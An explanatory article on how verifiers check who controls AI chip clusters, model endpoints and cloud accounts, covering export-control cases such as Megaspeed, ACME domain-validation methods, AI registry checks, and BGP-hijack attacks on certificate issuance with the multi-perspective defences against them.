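# Verifying who controls an AI compute cluster, a model endpoint or a cloud account

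## What controlling a cluster, an endpoint or an account means

Verifying control over AI computing resources means checking a party's claim that it controls a group of AI chips, the network address used to query a model, or an account at a cloud provider. Chip makers run these checks because US export rules restrict who may receive their most powerful products. Governments run them to enforce those rules and their own. Model developers run them before giving a customer access to a powerful model, and security testers run them because they need permission from whoever controls a system before they attack it. The party that claims control is the claimant, and the party that checks the claim is the verifier.

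An AI chip is a processor designed for the large matrix multiplications used to train and run neural networks. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example, and server makers usually mount eight of them in one machine. A cluster is many such servers connected by fast links so that they can share one job. An endpoint is the network address at which a model receives requests and returns answers. A cloud account is a customer's arrangement with a company that rents out computers over the internet. It has a bill, a set of permissions and secret credentials. Anyone who presents the right credentials can do whatever those permissions allow, which may include deleting everything in the account.

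### Kinds of control

Control of a cluster can mean several things. A company may have legal title to the hardware, and that company has a beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Whoever runs the building has physical custody. The operator administers the machines and can install software, create logins and wipe the disks. Someone holds the account credentials, someone decides which workload runs, and someone receives the benefit, such as a trained model or rental income. One firm can fill all of these roles, but with AI hardware they are often split among several parties.

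A leased cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, clearly shows that a cluster's owner and user can be different. The *Colossus 1* entry in the data centre directory of Epoch AI, a research institute, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as their user. The site has the computing power of roughly 276,000 H100s, and in May 2026 Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of it. But in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), the software developer Willison quotes a statement from the owner's side reserving the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. SpaceXAI should be able to show a verifier valid purchase invoices, and Anthropic should be able to run a particular computation on request, so each could pass a legitimate test of control. Epoch AI assigns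 rented compute to the cloud company in its ownership estimates, and in September 2026 it started a separate count of users with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

Someone who steals the key to an account can use the account without owning it. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that collected customer credentials exposed in public sources, used them to enter the customers' AI service accounts, and resold the access while the accounts still belonged to the customers. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports cases in which thieves were using an exposed credential in a resale service within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone noticed. A security vendor has some interest in alarming figures, but this kind of theft is plausible because the provider's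 computers accept a valid key from whoever sends it.

Lawful resale also separates the customer from the company that has the chips. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft obtains some of its compute from neoclouds, firms whose main business is renting out AI chips, and rents it to its own customers. The customer then has a contract with Microsoft, but the neocloud has the chips and may not know who the customer is. If the customer also resells the compute, the chain gets longer without any change in the hardware.

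Benefit is the hardest of these relations to observe. TechNode Global, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that four engineers from Beijing flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives, fed it into 300 rented servers and later took a few hundred gigabytes home. Their employer had set up a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors, and an offshore holding company, after Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly. Malaysia was still checking the reports that June (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025). If the account is right, checks would have found a Malaysian firm on the customer's papers and the chips in their expected location.

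Most of these separations occur in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that the US government put on a trade blacklist in November 2026 over the risk that chips might reach China. The company denies wrongdoing. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports from business filings that another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed, and that the same two people are the only listed officers of both. This identifies Megaspeed's direct legal owner, but not a human owner or the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain.

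Yet another company had custody of the servers at Megaspeed's largest site, which was in Malaysian halls belonging to Bridge Data Centres, a landlord owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026), Bridge told its lenders in February 2026 that another tenant had taken over all 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed, and it was unclear where the servers would go.

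The Straits Times reports in *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) that Reuters went through 110 internal entries and found that a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, was paying billions of dollars in refundable deposits for capacity. Even with those documents, Reuters could not establish who had ultimately used all the equipment. Fakti.bg reports in *Reuters: $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals* that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged its assets as collateral in deals with an Alibaba-linked firm. A pledge does not give the lender remote or physical access to the hardware, but it may let the lender take the hardware if the borrower defaults.

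### Names, keys and certificates

Most technical checks rely on a few tools that are not specific to AI. One is the domain name system (DNS), the worldwide directory that translates readable domain names, such as api.example.com, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Whoever can edit a domain's DNS records can point the name at any machine, including a stranger's, so someone can control the name without controlling the machine.

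A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares. To make a digital signature, a computer combines the private key with a message. Anyone who has the public key can then test whether the signature matches the message. The test fails if even one character of the message has changed, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that the private key was used to sign that exact message, but it doesn't show who used the key.

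TLS, the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses, encrypts the traffic between a user and a site. The site presents a TLS certificate, a file in which a certificate authority (an organisation that browser makers trust) ties a domain name to a public key. For the most common type of certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant could change something at the domain or in its DNS records. Such a certificate is evidence that the applicant controlled the domain on the day of issue, but it contains no information about the company behind the domain or the chips behind the server.

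Cloud accounts use two kinds of secret. An API key is a string that the customer's program sends with every request, so anyone who sees it can reuse it. A signing key stays with the customer, whose program sends only signatures made with it. A claimant with a signing key can therefore sign a test message for a verifier without giving the verifier access to the account.

### Claim, challenge, answer, verification

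Technical checks of control share one general form, whatever the resource:

1. The claimant P claims to control a resource R.
2. The verifier sends a challenge, a task or value that only the controller of R should be able to answer. It normally contains a nonce *n*, a random value for one-time use.
3. The claimant returns an answer.
4. The verifier tests the answer against something it already had good reason to connect with R, such as R's public key or its address.

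With a signature, the answer is Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ P ‖ R ‖ *t*), where *k* is R's private key, *t* is the time and ‖ joins the items in order into one message. The verifier accepts if the signature matches R's public key, if it issued *n* and has not yet seen an answer to it, and if *t* is recent. The chance of guessing a nonce of 128 random bits in advance is negligible, at 1 in 2¹²⁸. Including P, R and *t* in the signed message, which is called binding, ties the answer to one claimant, one resource and one occasion.

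Acceptance establishes only that someone who could use *k* signed a message naming P after the verifier issued *n*. Concluding that P controls R also requires assuming that the verifier has the right public key, that only R's controller can use the private key, and that the controller meant to vouch for P. A wrong or missing answer establishes even less, because a firm that controls a server can still misconfigure it on the day of the test.

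The same form applies to hardware. In attestation, a signing key inside the machine signs a statement about the machine's identity and software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips able to verify their location could let owners show cheaply that they still have the chips. It also treats physical tampering by well-resourced attackers as an unsolved problem. Such an attacker would break the assumption about who can use the key.

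Four failures recur across all these methods.

The claimant may relay the challenge by passing it to someone else's resource and returning the answer as its own. For example, a firm with no chips can forward every test question to a commercial AI service and send back the output. Binding, which here means putting the claimant's name in the message to be signed, helps if the real controller would refuse to sign a message naming another party. It doesn't help if the real controller is colluding with the claimant, or if the challenge looks like an ordinary request that the service would answer for any paying customer.

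An honest answer to a challenge can come from someone who controls only part of a shared resource. Under shared hosting, several unrelated customers use the same machine, address or domain, and a customer who can place a file on it has shown control of only a small part. Similarly, a tenant (a customer who runs work on someone else's machines) with one server in a 128-server cluster could answer many challenges from inside it.

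Answers also become outdated. A nonce stops a claimant from replaying last year's answer, but the facts can still change an hour after the test. Nvidia's staff saw large numbers of Megaspeed's servers in Bridge's halls in the autumn of 2025, but by the following February that observation was no longer evidence of where the servers would be.

Borrowed credentials are the worst of the four for a verifier, because the key and signature are valid even though the person using them has stolen the key or has it on loan. Such credentials are easy to find. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analysed one batch of stolen data, released in August 2026 with logs from 5,871 infected machines. It found thousands of unexpired session tokens (the temporary passes that keep a user logged in) for major technology and AI providers, plus dozens of working API keys. Okta sells identity software,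 so it has an interest in the problem, but criminals routinely trade data of this kind. To detect a borrowed key, the verifier needs evidence from outside the exchange, such as cloud providers' records linking an account's use to a real-world customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators build on the providers' ability to make that link.

### A neocloud in Johor

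Suppose a neocloud in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, says that it owns 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, serves a model at api.example.com from its own cloud account, and rents nothing to companies owned from China. The firm is invented, but its size is realistic. Mint's *Who is behind China's $270 million AI server network?* describes an equipment lease in Shanghai that covered 128 servers of eight chips each, also 1,024 in total. Speedmatrix's largest listed order for H100 servers was US$578 million for 2,362 of them. At that price, the Johor firm's 128 servers would cost about US$31 million.

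Such a cluster is nearly invisible from outside. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a real campus in Johor, using satellite and drone imagery, company disclosures and models of the cooling equipment. It estimates that the campus has 584,000 H100-equivalents, but lists the owner of the chips as unknown. The invented firm's cluster would make up less than 0.2 per cent of that campus.

Ownership matters to whoever sold the chips and to any bank that lends against them, because the bank needs to know that no other lender has a prior claim. Malaysia's government cares more about whether the chips have stayed in the country. It requires no permit to import them, but since July 2025 it has required one to export powerful US AI chips. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that the trade ministry and customs are trying to find out whether Speedmatrix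 sent any abroad. The ministry added that its visits to data centres should not be "taken to mean that a company has been cleared". Lowyat.NET's *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law* describes a planned law that would require operators to disclose their identity, the location of their facilities, their electricity use and the number of AI chips they have imported.

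Customers who send confidential data to api.example.com want to know that only the Johor firm receives it. A developer that has licensed its model to the firm wants to know that the endpoint runs that model. A security tester has the most to lose from a mistake about the cloud account, because a domain holder's permission does not extend to machines that belong to someone else. The statement also leaves open whether the model runs on the 1,024 chips in Johor. A model served from a cloud account may run on rented machines in another country while the chips do something entirely different. Sound proof of control over the chips and over the endpoint would not show that the two are connected.

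The claim about Chinese customers matters to the chip seller, to a landlord with nervous lenders and above all to the US government, whose new rules cover data-centre operators in Malaysia that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Unlike the rest of the statement, it is a negative claim about every customer, including customers of customers, so a nonce cannot prove it. Checking it requires paperwork and know your customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for.

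| Part of the claim | Evidence that could support it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The firm owns 1,024 H100s | Invoices and delivery papers with serial numbers; a search for pledges to lenders | Where the chips are now and who uses them |
| The chips are in Johor | Attestation, signal-timing measurements, an inspector's count | Who owns them; what happens after the check |
| The firm administers them | Attestation that the machines run software of the verifier's choosing, installed on request | Whether the firm acts for someone else |
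| The firm controls api.example.com | A token from the verifier, placed at the address or in the domain's DNS records | Which machines lie behind the address |
| The cloud account is its own | A fresh request signed with the account's credentials; the provider's confirmation of the customer's name | Whether the credentials are borrowed; who stands behind the named customer |
| A particular model answers there | Tests of the model's outputs | Who runs the model, and on which chips |
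| No customer is owned from China | Contracts, billing and usage records, and KYC files for every customer | Resale by customers; hidden owners |

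## Placing a secret token at a web address

The Johor firm claims to control the domain name api.example.com. To check this, a verifier can give the firm a random string and ask it to publish the string where only the name's controller can write. Certificate authorities do this automatically, using a protocol called ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment). *RFC 8555* (Barnes, 2019), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard that defines ACME, requires the claimant in every ACME challenge to hold the private key of the account that requested the certificate and to control the domain name.

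### Three ways to answer

A claimant first creates an ACME account, which is mainly a key pair, and signs each request to the authority with the private key. When it requests a certificate, the authority replies with a token *T*, a random value of at least 128 bits. The claimant's software then computes the answer

*A* = *T* ‖ "." ‖ base64url(SHA-256(*K*))

where *K* is the account's public key. SHA-256 is a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Base64url is a way of writing binary data in characters that are safe in web addresses.

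*A* doesn't have to stay secret. Anyone who knows the token and the public key can compute it. The evidence comes from where *A* appears, together with the signatures on the account's requests.

In HTTP-01, the claimant saves *A* as a file at http://api.example.com/.well-known/acme-challenge/*T* and tells the authority that the file is ready. The authority looks up the name's address in DNS, fetches the file over an unencrypted connection and compares it with the *A* it computed itself. If the name has several addresses, the authority needs to try only one. Barnes rules out an encrypted connection for the first request because many web servers on shared machines make one customer's site the default for encrypted connections, often without the administrator realising. That customer could then answer the authority's request for another customer's name.

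In DNS-01, the claimant publishes SHA-256(*A*) at _acme-challenge.api.example.com in a TXT record, a DNS entry that holds free text. The authority reads the record without contacting the web server. Frank (2026), writing for the certificate authority Let's Encrypt in *DNS-PERSIST-01*, says DNS-01 was long the only option for customers who wanted to keep their machines off the public internet or needed a wildcard certificate, which covers all the names directly under a domain. But DNS changes take time to spread, each new check requires another change, and companies often end up storing the credentials for editing DNS on many machines.

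Shoemaker's *RFC 8737* specifies TLS-ALPN-01, a check that uses the opening messages of an encrypted connection. The Server Name Indication (SNI) field in these messages contains the name of the site the visitor wants, since one machine may serve thousands of sites. The Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation (ALPN) field lists the protocols the visitor can use. The authority connects to the server, puts api.example.com in the SNI field and offers only the protocol acme-tls/1, which exists solely for these checks. The server must accept that protocol and return a certificate with api.example.com as its only name and SHA-256(*A*) in a special field. The claimant makes this certificate itself. The authority then closes the connection without requesting a page.

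### What the fingerprint prevents

Suppose an attacker can intercept messages between a domain's holder and the authority, perhaps by working inside a content delivery network (CDN), a service that passes web traffic through its own servers, that the authority uses. When the holder requests a certificate, the attacker blocks the request and sends an identical one from its own account. The authority issues a token for the attacker's account. The attacker forwards the token to the holder, who publishes it in good faith.

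If the token alone were the answer, the authority would find it in the right place and conclude that the attacker controlled the domain. With the fingerprint, the authority looks for an answer computed from the attacker's public key, but the holder's software has used the holder's key, so the answers don't match and the check fails. An eavesdropper who copies a correct answer can't use it for another account either. The fingerprint also prevents a false pass when a web server's error page repeats the requested address, because the page would contain the token, which is part of the address, but not the fingerprint.

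This method gives no protection against someone who can change what the authority finds when it visits the domain. Barnes concedes that nothing can be done about tampering by a domain holder's own hosting provider, because the provider's version of the site is the real one to the outside world. Attackers can sometimes gain similar control by hijacking internet routes or taking over abandoned addresses.

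### A DNS record that stays in place

A newer method, DNS-PERSIST-01, replaces the token with a standing permission. The domain holder publishes a TXT record at _validation-persist.example.com containing the name of a certificate authority and the web address that identifies an ACME account. While the record exists, that account can use it to pass new checks. By default, the permission covers only the exact domain name and never expires, but the holder can extend it to all subdomains or add an end date.

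Without a token, the record shows only that someone could once edit the domain's DNS and that nobody has removed the entry since. *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Challenge for Persistent DNS TXT Record Validation* (Heurich, Birge-Lee and Slaughter, 2026) warns that a thief with the account's private key could obtain certificates immediately, without access to DNS. Frank argues for the method because companies no longer need to spread DNS credentials across their systems, though they then have to guard the account key much more carefully. That may well be a good trade for a company renewing thousands of certificates, but it's a bad one for a verifier who wants to know who controls a name today.

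As a side effect, the records could also help investigators, because anyone can read them and two domains that name the same account probably share infrastructure. Heurich and colleagues treat this visibility as a privacy risk and suggest that authorities issue a different account address for each domain.

DNS-PERSIST-01 is not yet in general use. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, approved it unanimously in October 2025, and Frank expected Let's Encrypt to offer it in the second quarter of 2026. But the IETF specification was still a working draft in August 2026. Users report in *Dns-persist-01 deployment status and timeline*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, that the method runs on its test system. Someone replying there on behalf of Let's Encrypt ruled out full deployment until the working group settles an objection to the record's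 contents.

Aaron (2026), writing for Let's Encrypt on the working group's mailing list, explained the objection. The claimant gets the account's address from a server it believes to be the authority's. If that server belongs to an impostor, it could supply the address of the impostor's own account at the real authority, and the claimant would then publish a record entitling the impostor to certificates for the domain. In the older methods, the claimant's software computes the fingerprint from its own key, so this substitution fails. Aaron wants the new record to include something the claimant computes itself, such as a value derived from the account key.

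Heurich and colleagues point out that a dishonest authority would gain nothing by substituting an account, since it can already issue certificates for any domain. That reasoning doesn't cover an impostor, who can't issue them. Their draft advises domain holders to get the account's address only through an authenticated channel, which would help if everyone did it. A drawback of Aaron's repair is that a record containing the key would need updating whenever the account's owner replaced the key, whereas the account's address stays the same.

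### AI registries and app stores

AI services have adopted the same kind of check. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. MCP has a public registry, still in preview, where each server's name begins with a namespace belonging to its publisher. According to the MCP documentation, a developer must log in to the code-hosting site GitHub as alice to publish under io.github.alice, and must prove control of example.com to publish under com.example.

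To prove control of a domain, the developer creates a key pair and publishes the public key, either in a TXT record at example.com itself or in a file at https://example.com/.well-known/mcp-registry-auth. At login, the developer's software signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the published key. The timestamp serves as a nonce. The public key stays in place between logins, as a DNS-PERSIST-01 record does, but the developer generated it, so the substitution Aaron worries about doesn't arise.

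Old keys are a greater concern. The registry tries every valid key it finds at the domain, so a contractor who has left could still log in if nobody removed their key. The registry has already tightened its rules for GitHub organisations. Ordinary members used to be able to publish under the organisation's name, but the registry now requires the owner role because a member could otherwise overwrite servers published by others.

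ChatGPT's directory uses a simpler check. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* (OpenAI now calls ChatGPT apps plugins) requires a developer whose app uses an MCP server to serve a token as plain text at /.well-known/openai-apps-challenge. The file must contain only the token and be on the server's own host or an eligible parent domain. OpenAI presumably knows which submission the token belongs to, but the file has no separate fingerprint that the site's administrator can compare with the developer's key. An administrator who publishes a token received by email may therefore be approving a stranger's app.

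The domain check may also connect to the server differently from ChatGPT's later requests. In */.well-known/openai-apps-challenge call during app submission does not support mTLS*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a server that accepted only connections authenticated with ChatGPT's own certificate. The server rejected the domain check until the developer turned that requirement off. Someone replied that leaving out the certificate appeared to be intentional. If so, a server can distinguish the check from later requests, and its operator could answer the check locally while sending everything else to another machine.

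Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, find and instruct one another. The operator publishes an agent card, a file at /.well-known/agent-card.json that lists the agent's name, skills and network addresses, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. Signing the card is optional. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signer first puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order of entries and no spare spaces, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The signer then signs the result and attaches the name of the key and a web address where clients can fetch the matching public key.

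A forger can do all of this with its own key and web address, and the signature will verify. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article on the site of the software vendor API7, therefore recommends that clients decide in advance which signers and sources of keys to accept. Even a trusted signer may list an endpoint that belongs to someone else, by mistake or on purpose. The client sends no challenge to the endpoint, so a valid signature shows who signed the card but not whether the signer controls the address on it. An old card will also still verify after the agent has moved.

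### Redirects

A redirect is a web server's reply that sends the visitor to another address. Barnes recommends that certificate authorities follow redirects, since a company with many sites may want one central server to answer all its challenges. But many redirects are set up for other reasons. Suppose example.com's old marketing site redirects requests for unknown pages to a partner's domain. If the partner asks for a certificate for the old site, the authority will request a challenge file that the old site doesn't have, follow the redirect and find the correct answer on the partner's server. The partner can then obtain a certificate for a name it never controlled.

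A verifier makes the opposite mistake if it credits the claimant with controlling the last host it reached instead of the host it asked about. A claimant could place the token on a platform where anyone can post text, then redirect the verifier there from its own site. That verifier would wrongly conclude that the claimant controls the platform.

Redirects also put the verifier's systems at risk. An attacker may redirect the request to a machine inside the verifier's private network, and if the verifier's error message includes part of the reply, the attacker can read that part. Barnes advises authorities to send these requests only to servers on the public internet. The MCP registry rejects private addresses and does not follow redirects. As a result, an honest developer whose site redirects example.com to www.example.com will fail the file check until the file is available without the redirect.

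### Shared hosting and TLS-SNI-01

HTTP-01 assumes that only a site's administrator can write to the .well-known directory. If a server lets ordinary users create files there, any of them can obtain a certificate for the whole hostname.

AI platforms can have a related problem when they host several customers' tools at different paths on one host. In *ChatGPT App Submission's Domain verification step does not support subpath-hosted MCP servers*, a developer with a server at an address like example.com/api/mcp complains that OpenAI's verifier removed the path and looked for the token at the root of the host. This is inconvenient for a tenant who controls only that path, but accepting a token there would be worse, because the tenant could then pass the check for a whole host that it shares with other customers. The platform's administrator, however, can pass the check for every server on the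 host, including those that tenants run.

TLS-SNI-01, a method in early versions of ACME, failed on shared hosting. The authority constructed a test name from the challenge, connected to the machine at the domain's address with that name in the SNI field, and checked whether the server returned a suitable certificate for it. The designers assumed that a hosting company would let customers answer only for names they had registered with it.

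Frans Rosen discovered that several large providers didn't enforce this. Suppose Alice and Bob are customers of one of these providers and their sites share an address. Alice asks the authority for a certificate for Bob's domain and then claims the test name at the provider, which accepts because no other customer is using it. The authority looks up Bob's domain, connects to the shared machine and asks for the test name. The provider sends the connection to Alice's site, whose certificate satisfies the check, and the authority concludes that she controls Bob's domain.

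The cryptography worked as intended. Neither a fresh nonce nor a tie to Alice's account would have helped, because she was answering her own challenge. The authority relied on how hosting companies routed connections, which it could not inspect.

ACME's designers withdrew TLS-SNI-01 in 2018, and RFC 8555 reserves its name so that no later method can use it. *ACME TLS ALPN Challenge Extension* (Shoemaker, 2018) describes the replacement, TLS-ALPN-01, which had reached the working group's final round of comments by August of that year. The authority now asks for the real domain instead of a constructed name, and Bob will normally have registered that domain with the provider already. The provider must also have deliberately installed support for acme-tls/1, so a provider that has done nothing will fail the new check, whereas under TLS-SNI-01 it could let the wrong customer pass.

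Shoemaker still relies on providers to keep their customers' names separate. He advises them to generate the validation certificates themselves rather than accept any from customers.

### Choosing a repair

Refusing redirects eliminates the catch-all problem but turns away some honest claimants. To allow central challenge servers, a verifier could also request a made-up address elsewhere on the site. If the site redirects both requests to the same host, the redirect is probably a catch-all and the verifier should reject the answer.

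Reserving paths takes little work, but each hosting company has to know which ones to reserve. ACME, the MCP registry, ChatGPT and A2A use four different paths under .well-known, so a platform may protect ACME's and leave the others open. Blocking customers from writing anywhere in that directory on a shared hostname would be simpler.

Checking the exact host matters when subdomains belong to different people. A token at example.com is reasonable evidence of who controls api.example.com if one company runs both, but on a platform that gives each customer a subdomain, a token at the parent domain is almost no evidence of who controls a customer's subdomain. Barnes includes the Public Suffix List among the further checks an authority might make. The list is a public catalogue of names, such as github.io, under which unrelated parties can hold subdomains. The same reasoning supports DNS-PERSIST-01's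 default of covering only one exact name.

DNS is the best of these options for proving control of a name. HTTP-01 already depends on DNS, since the authority must look up the server's address, so putting the answer in a DNS record removes the web server from the check. Redirects, writable directories and the way a shared machine routes connections then no longer matter. The main drawback is that an attacker can do far more harm with credentials for editing DNS than with permission to write one file. Forged DNS replies remain a danger, which authorities can reduce by checking DNSSEC signatures, where a domain has them, and by repeating the lookup from several parts of the internet.

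Someone can control a domain name without controlling the machine it points to, so a verifier checking the endpoint should also ask the claimant to place a file containing the token at its web address.

### What api.example.com's answer leaves open

To test the Johor firm, a verifier could send a fresh nonce and ask for an answer that combines it with the fingerprint of a key the firm has already registered. The firm would publish this answer in a DNS record for api.example.com and in a file on that host, and the verifier would not follow redirects when fetching the file. If both copies are correct, the firm, or someone cooperating with it, was able to edit the name's DNS records and place a file on whichever machine answered the request.

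That machine may have nothing to do with the model. Large sites often use a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers and can be set to send requests for .well-known files to a small web server and requests for the model somewhere else. The token would be the same whether the model ran on the firm's own chips, on rented ones or at a commercial AI service, because returning it doesn't involve an AI chip. A TLS certificate doesn't solve this problem unless separate evidence from attested hardware connects its key to a particular machine.

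The token also doesn't establish who the owner is, since a web agency or an employee may have registered the domain and may publish the token whenever the firm asks. OpenAI separately requires developers to complete an individual or business verification before they publish under a personal or company name. After publication, it scans the MCP server's tools every day. These scans should reveal a change in the tools, but not a takeover of the company and its domain that leaves the tools unchanged.

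## Hijacked routes and abandoned addresses

A claimant can pass a token check while controlling neither the name nor the server. An impostor can return the correct token from their own machine if the verifier's request is diverted there on its way to api.example.com. A stranger can also pass by renting an address that the Johor firm has given up, if the name still points to it.

### How networks announce their addresses

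The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, such as telecoms companies, cloud providers and universities. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. When a network announces a block of consecutive addresses, called a prefix, its neighbours add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on. Within minutes, routers around the world have a route to that block. The announcements carry no signature, so a network that announces someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, may receive traffic meant for them. Engineers call this a BGP hijack.

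The damage from a hijack depends on the size of the announced block. A /23 block contains 512 addresses and a /24 contains 256. Routers choose the smallest announced block that contains the destination. If the Johor firm announces a /23 and a hijacker announces a /24 inside it, traffic for those 256 addresses goes to the hijacker from almost everywhere. Most networks ignore blocks smaller than a /24, so a firm that announces a /24 avoids being hijacked through a smaller block.

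A hijacker can still announce the same /24 as the firm. Each network then chooses between the two announcements, based mainly on its business relationships and path length. Networks near the hijacker tend to send their traffic to the hijacker, while those near the firm still reach the firm.

A certificate authority in the captured part of the internet will fetch its token from the hijacker. The token and the key fingerprint will be correct because the hijacker requested the certificate from its own account.

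### Five authorities, five certificates

Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues demonstrated this attack in *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018). They registered domains for the test and used only addresses assigned to them through a research testbed, so no real users were affected. The victim server, in Ohio, announced a /23 through a network in Los Angeles. The attacking server, in London, announced a /24 inside that block through an internet exchange in Amsterdam. After several minutes, the researchers applied for certificates for the victim's domain.

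All five of the largest certificate authorities issued a certificate. Let's Encrypt took 35 seconds, Comodo 51 seconds, GlobalSign four minutes, Symantec six minutes and GoDaddy just under ten, with the longer times spent mostly on filling in web forms by hand. No authority had a person look at the request, and according to the server logs, none repeated the check from a second location. The researchers also obtained a certificate by announcing an address block of the same size as the victim's, after finding an authority in the part of the internet they had captured. Hijacking the victim's DNS server also worked, because it let them give the authority a false address for the website.

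In another variant, they kept a route to the real server open and forwarded ordinary visitors' traffic along it, while answering the authority themselves. A simulated user noticed no interruption, even after the attacking server began decrypting the user's traffic. A domain holder therefore can't rely on an outage to warn of an attack.

To estimate how many sites were exposed, Birge-Lee and colleagues collected 1.8 million certificates and found that 72 per cent of the domains were in address blocks larger than a /24. Using a model of the internet's routes, they also estimated that an average of 70 per cent of networks could hijack a given domain with a same-size announcement if the attacker chose the weakest of ten authorities. The 72 per cent figure overstates how often an attack would work, because it is based only on block sizes and ignores any filtering of false announcements.

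### The KLAYswap theft

On 3 February 2022, attackers used a route hijack and a fraudulent certificate to steal about US$2 million from users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. KLAYswap's web page loaded code from developers.kakao.com, a site run by the technology company Kakao. As Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues explain in *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security to steal $2 million*, the attackers announced routes to the address blocks containing that site, then asked the certificate authority ZeroSSL for a certificate. ZeroSSL's check went to the attackers' machine and passed.

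KLAYswap's customers then downloaded altered code over a connection that their browsers showed as secure, and the code redirected their transfers to the attackers. The attackers withdrew the false routes after several hours. They had planned the theft months in advance, according to The Record's *KLAYswap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack* (2022).

Phillip Hallam-Baker, who helped to design the web's certificate system, blamed the exchange in a comment under the article. He argued that a payment system that depends on code running in the customer's browser is unsafe anyway. Birge-Lee replied that KLAYswap could have avoided loading code from outside, but that the attackers could then have hijacked KLAYswap's own domain. In that case, they could still have obtained a false certificate, but for KLAYswap's domain.

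An AI endpoint would also be a worthwhile target. Every request a customer's program sends to api.example.com includes an API key and the full text of the prompt, so an impostor with a valid certificate could collect both.

### Checking from several places

A same-size hijack captures only part of the internet, so an authority can often detect one by repeating its check from elsewhere. The CA/Browser Forum calls this multi-perspective issuance corroboration, and made it compulsory with *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), which passed without opposition. The procedure in the Forum's rules, under the heading *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, works roughly like this:

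1. The authority checks the token from its main location, the primary perspective.
2. It repeats the check from *N* remote perspectives, each at least 500 km from the primary and from one another. They must not share stored DNS answers, since one false answer could then mislead them all.
3. It counts the remote perspectives that disagree with the primary's result.
4. It issues the certificate only if the primary check passed and the number of disagreements is within the limit. The limit is one if *N* is between two and five, and two if *N* is six or more.

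The authority must also repeat its check of the domain's CAA record, a DNS entry in which the holder lists the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the name. The Forum introduced the requirements in stages:

| From | Remote perspectives required | If too many disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | The authority may still issue |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | It must refuse |
| 15 March 2026 | 3, with those that agree in at least two regions | It must refuse |
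| 15 June 2026 | 4, same regional condition | It must refuse |
| 15 December 2026 | 5, same regional condition | It must refuse |

The regions are the areas served by the five registries that hand out internet addresses. Bonjean (2026), in *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*, asked whether the machines had to be in different regions or just use addresses from different registries. Let's Encrypt and Birge-Lee agreed in their replies that physical location was what mattered, because companies use addresses from one registry all over the world, and routes depend much more on where a machine is than on which registry issued its address.

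Suppose a hijacker in Europe announces the same block as the Johor firm. The authority's primary perspective is in Ohio, and its five remote ones are in Frankfurt, Stockholm, São Paulo, Singapore and Tokyo. The hijack captures requests from Ohio, Frankfurt, Stockholm and São Paulo, but those from Singapore and Tokyo still reach Johor, where the server doesn't have the token. The authority refuses because two remote perspectives can't confirm the token and the limit is one.

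If the hijacker also captures traffic from the authority's machine in Tokyo, only the one in Singapore reaches the real server and finds no token there. The authority may now issue the certificate despite that failed check.

A rough calculation shows how much this tolerance costs. Let *p* be the chance that the hijack captures any one perspective, and assume that the six outcomes are independent. The chance of a fraudulent certificate is

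*p* × [*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*)]

With *p* = 0.6, this is about 20 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a check from one place and 5 per cent if all six had to agree. The real figures would be worse, because perspectives in the same part of the world often share routes, so a hijacker tends to capture them together.

### Measured resistance

Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, simulated same-size hijacks against about a million domains that used Let's Encrypt. For each domain, they calculated the share of networks that could not obtain a fraudulent certificate. The median was 76 per cent with one perspective and 88.6 per cent with Let's Encrypt's several perspectives. Requiring every perspective to agree raised it to 96.5 per cent, and also adding two perspectives at other cloud companies raised it to 99.3 per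 cent.

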